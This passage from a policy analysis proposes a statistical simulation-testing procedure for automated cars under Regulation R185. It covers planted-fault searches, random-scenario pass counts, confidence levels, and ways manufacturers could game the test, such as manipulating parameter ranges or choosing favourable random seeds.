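The first step takes at most 58,000 simulations, which is 40 days on one computer or four days on ten. The manufacturer could reuse the result for later versions as long as the search, the ranges and the robustness formula stay the same. It would also need to repeat the step after a major change to the driving software, which could alter how the robustness value behaves. Steps 3 and 4 need 4,995 simulations for every version, or three and a half days on one computer.

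An assessor could probably run the fourth step under R185 as a confirmatory test, which checks the manufacturer's own results. The Commission's proposed guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, allows confirmatory tests in simulation if the scenarios are within the toolchain's scope.

If the car passes everything, we can claim with 95% confidence that its failure volume is below 0.001, and, also with 95% confidence, that the search had a probability of at least 0.9 of finding a fault of the described kind. The procedure as a whole therefore has at most a 10% chance of supporting a false claim. Someone who gave the car a 50% chance of having one such fault before the search should now put that chance at 9% or less. A second search might not lower it much, because a power of 0.9 can mean either that every fault has a 90% chance of being found or that the search always finds nine faults in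 ten and never finds the tenth.

Some defects escape both parts. If region A were half as wide in each of its three parameters, its volume would be 0.000125. The 2,995 random tests would have only a 31% chance of hitting it, and the adaptive search would have no slope to follow. This limitation should be stated in the requirement, so that nobody reads a pass as ruling out such defects.

### Good searches and good cars that fail

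A rule that allows no misses also rejects many searches and cars that should pass. A search with a power of 0.99 finds all 29 faults only 75% of the time. A car with a failure volume of 0.0001, a tenth of the limit, fails at least one of 2,995 random tests 26% of the time.

Larger tests that tolerate one miss are fairer, provided the plan allows for the miss from the start.

| Test | Chance that a search or car at the limit passes | Chance that a much better one passes |
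|---|---|---|
| 29 faults, no misses | 4.7% | 75% (power 0.99) |
| 46 faults, at most one miss | 4.8% | 92% (power 0.99) |
| 2,995 random tests, no failures | 5% | 74% (failure volume 0.0001) |
| 4,742 random tests, at most one failure | 5% | 92% (failure volume 0.0001) |

The authority can easily defend tolerating a missed planted fault, but tolerating a failure in the random tests is harder to defend because it would mean approving a car with a known counterexample. The authority may prefer to require a repair and accept that some good cars will need a second attempt.

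### Loopholes

The simplest way for a manufacturer to avoid a failure in the test is to narrow the parameter ranges. Region A lies at fog densities between 0.7 and 0.8 on the scaled range. If the manufacturer ends the range at 0.7, the test will miss the defect, but the car will still have it on the road. The requirement can prevent this by making every excluded condition a driving restriction. A car whose test excluded dense fog would then have to detect dense fog and not drive in it.

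Wider ranges can also hide a defect. Suppose the manufacturer makes the range of starting times four times as long by adding times at which the pedestrian steps out well after the car has passed, so that no car could fail. Region A now fills 0.00025 of the space, and the chance that 2,995 tests hit it at least once falls from 95% to 53%. An assessor can detect the padding with the car that doesn't react, described earlier, and should leave out of the count any scenario in which that car passes.

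The assessor has to draw the random seed because a manufacturer could try seeds until it found one that gave a list of scenarios its car passes. A car with region A passes about 1 in 20 lists of 2,995 scenarios. The manufacturer can abandon each list at the first failure, so finding one the car passes takes about 19,000 simulations on average, or 13 days on one computer, and the log of that list would show no failures. If the assessor draws the seed only after receiving the software's fingerprint, the manufacturer can't search for such a list or adjust the software to the one it gets. Taking the seed from a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery on a date fixed in advance, would also protect the manufacturer against a biased assessor.

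Planted faults need similar protection, even when a separate team places them. A manufacturer can fail the first step, adjust the search until it finds the same 29 faults, and pass without improving the search for any others. Each attempt therefore needs new faults in new places. Even then, a search with a power of 0.9 has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the requirement has to limit the number of attempts or make each one harder than the last.

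Halving the permitted risk at each attempt, as described earlier, solves the same problem for the random tests. A manufacturer's private tests don't need to count as attempts, because even thousands of them may only help it find and repair more defects, and the car still faces scenarios in the official test that nobody has seen. Failed official attempts do have to count, and authorities would need to share their records of them. Countries that apply R185 recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could otherwise take a rejected car to another authority and start again from the first attempt.

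### The case against fixed numbers

The most obvious objection is the number of simulations. A car may need tests in 100 logical scenarios, and steps 3 and 4 would then take about 500,000 simulations for each new version, or almost a year on one computer. Measuring the search's power separately in all 100 scenarios could take another 5.8 million. With 1,000 computers, however, the tests for a new version take just over eight hours and the power measurements four days. A manufacturer can also reduce the number of runs by setting a looser limit for scenarios where less harm is possible. For example, a limit of 0.01, which takes 299 random tests, might be enough for a scenario in which the worst outcome is a scraped kerb.

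If each of 100 scenarios has its own claim at 95% confidence, up to five of those claims could be wrong on average. If an authority wants 95% confidence in all 100 together, each scenario needs 7,598 random passes, two and a half times as many as before, because the risk of error per scenario must be 100 times smaller.

Some regulators also start from a short list of chosen scenarios, an approach France's transport ministry describes in a report by its directorate DGITM (2023). Even a rare scenario can be included if it represents a whole family of scenarios, is very dangerous, or is taught by driving instructors. The directorate asks how a restricted selection can be consistent with a quantified approach that considers all events. A fixed list can't produce a failure rate, but it guarantees that the car faces a known hazard, which 2,995 random tests may never include. An authority could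 require both kinds of test, as long as it doesn't count the fixed scenarios as random tests.

Critics of pass marks also worry that manufacturers will work towards the mark instead of towards safety. This is a serious risk with a published list of tests, because engineers can fix exactly what is on the list. If scenarios are drawn at random after the software is frozen, the only reliable way to pass is to make the car fail in less of the parameter space. Manufacturers then have more reason to seek a favourable definition of that space, so the assessor should spend more time on the parameter ranges than on the statistics.

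The hardest objection to answer is that readers can infer more safety from the numbers than the search has shown. R185 compares the car with a competent and careful driver. If real crossings were spread evenly over the cube, a failure volume of 0.001 would mean hitting or nearly hitting one in a thousand pedestrians who step out. A car that met one such pedestrian a day would hit or nearly hit one about every three years, which few people would call careful driving. A limit of one in a million would be more fitting, and demonstrating it takes about three million random passes.

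The obstacle is the simulator's accuracy rather than computing time, since three million simulations take two days on 1,000 computers. To apply the resulting limit on failure volume to the real car, the manufacturer would have to show that fewer than about one simulated pass in a million would be a failure on the road, and no track programme could test that directly. A requirement for 2,995 passes is therefore best treated as a minimum that rejects most cars with a failure volume above 0.001. Evidence that the car performs as well as a careful driver has to come from the rest of the safety case.

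Leaving the numbers out would make these uncertainties harder to see without removing them, because a reader can't challenge "reasonable coverage" the way 0.001 was challenged in the last two paragraphs. The figure also need not be the same for every car. R185 already requires manufacturers to state metrics and targets, and an authority could accept different values from different manufacturers while insisting that each fill in every field before the first simulation.
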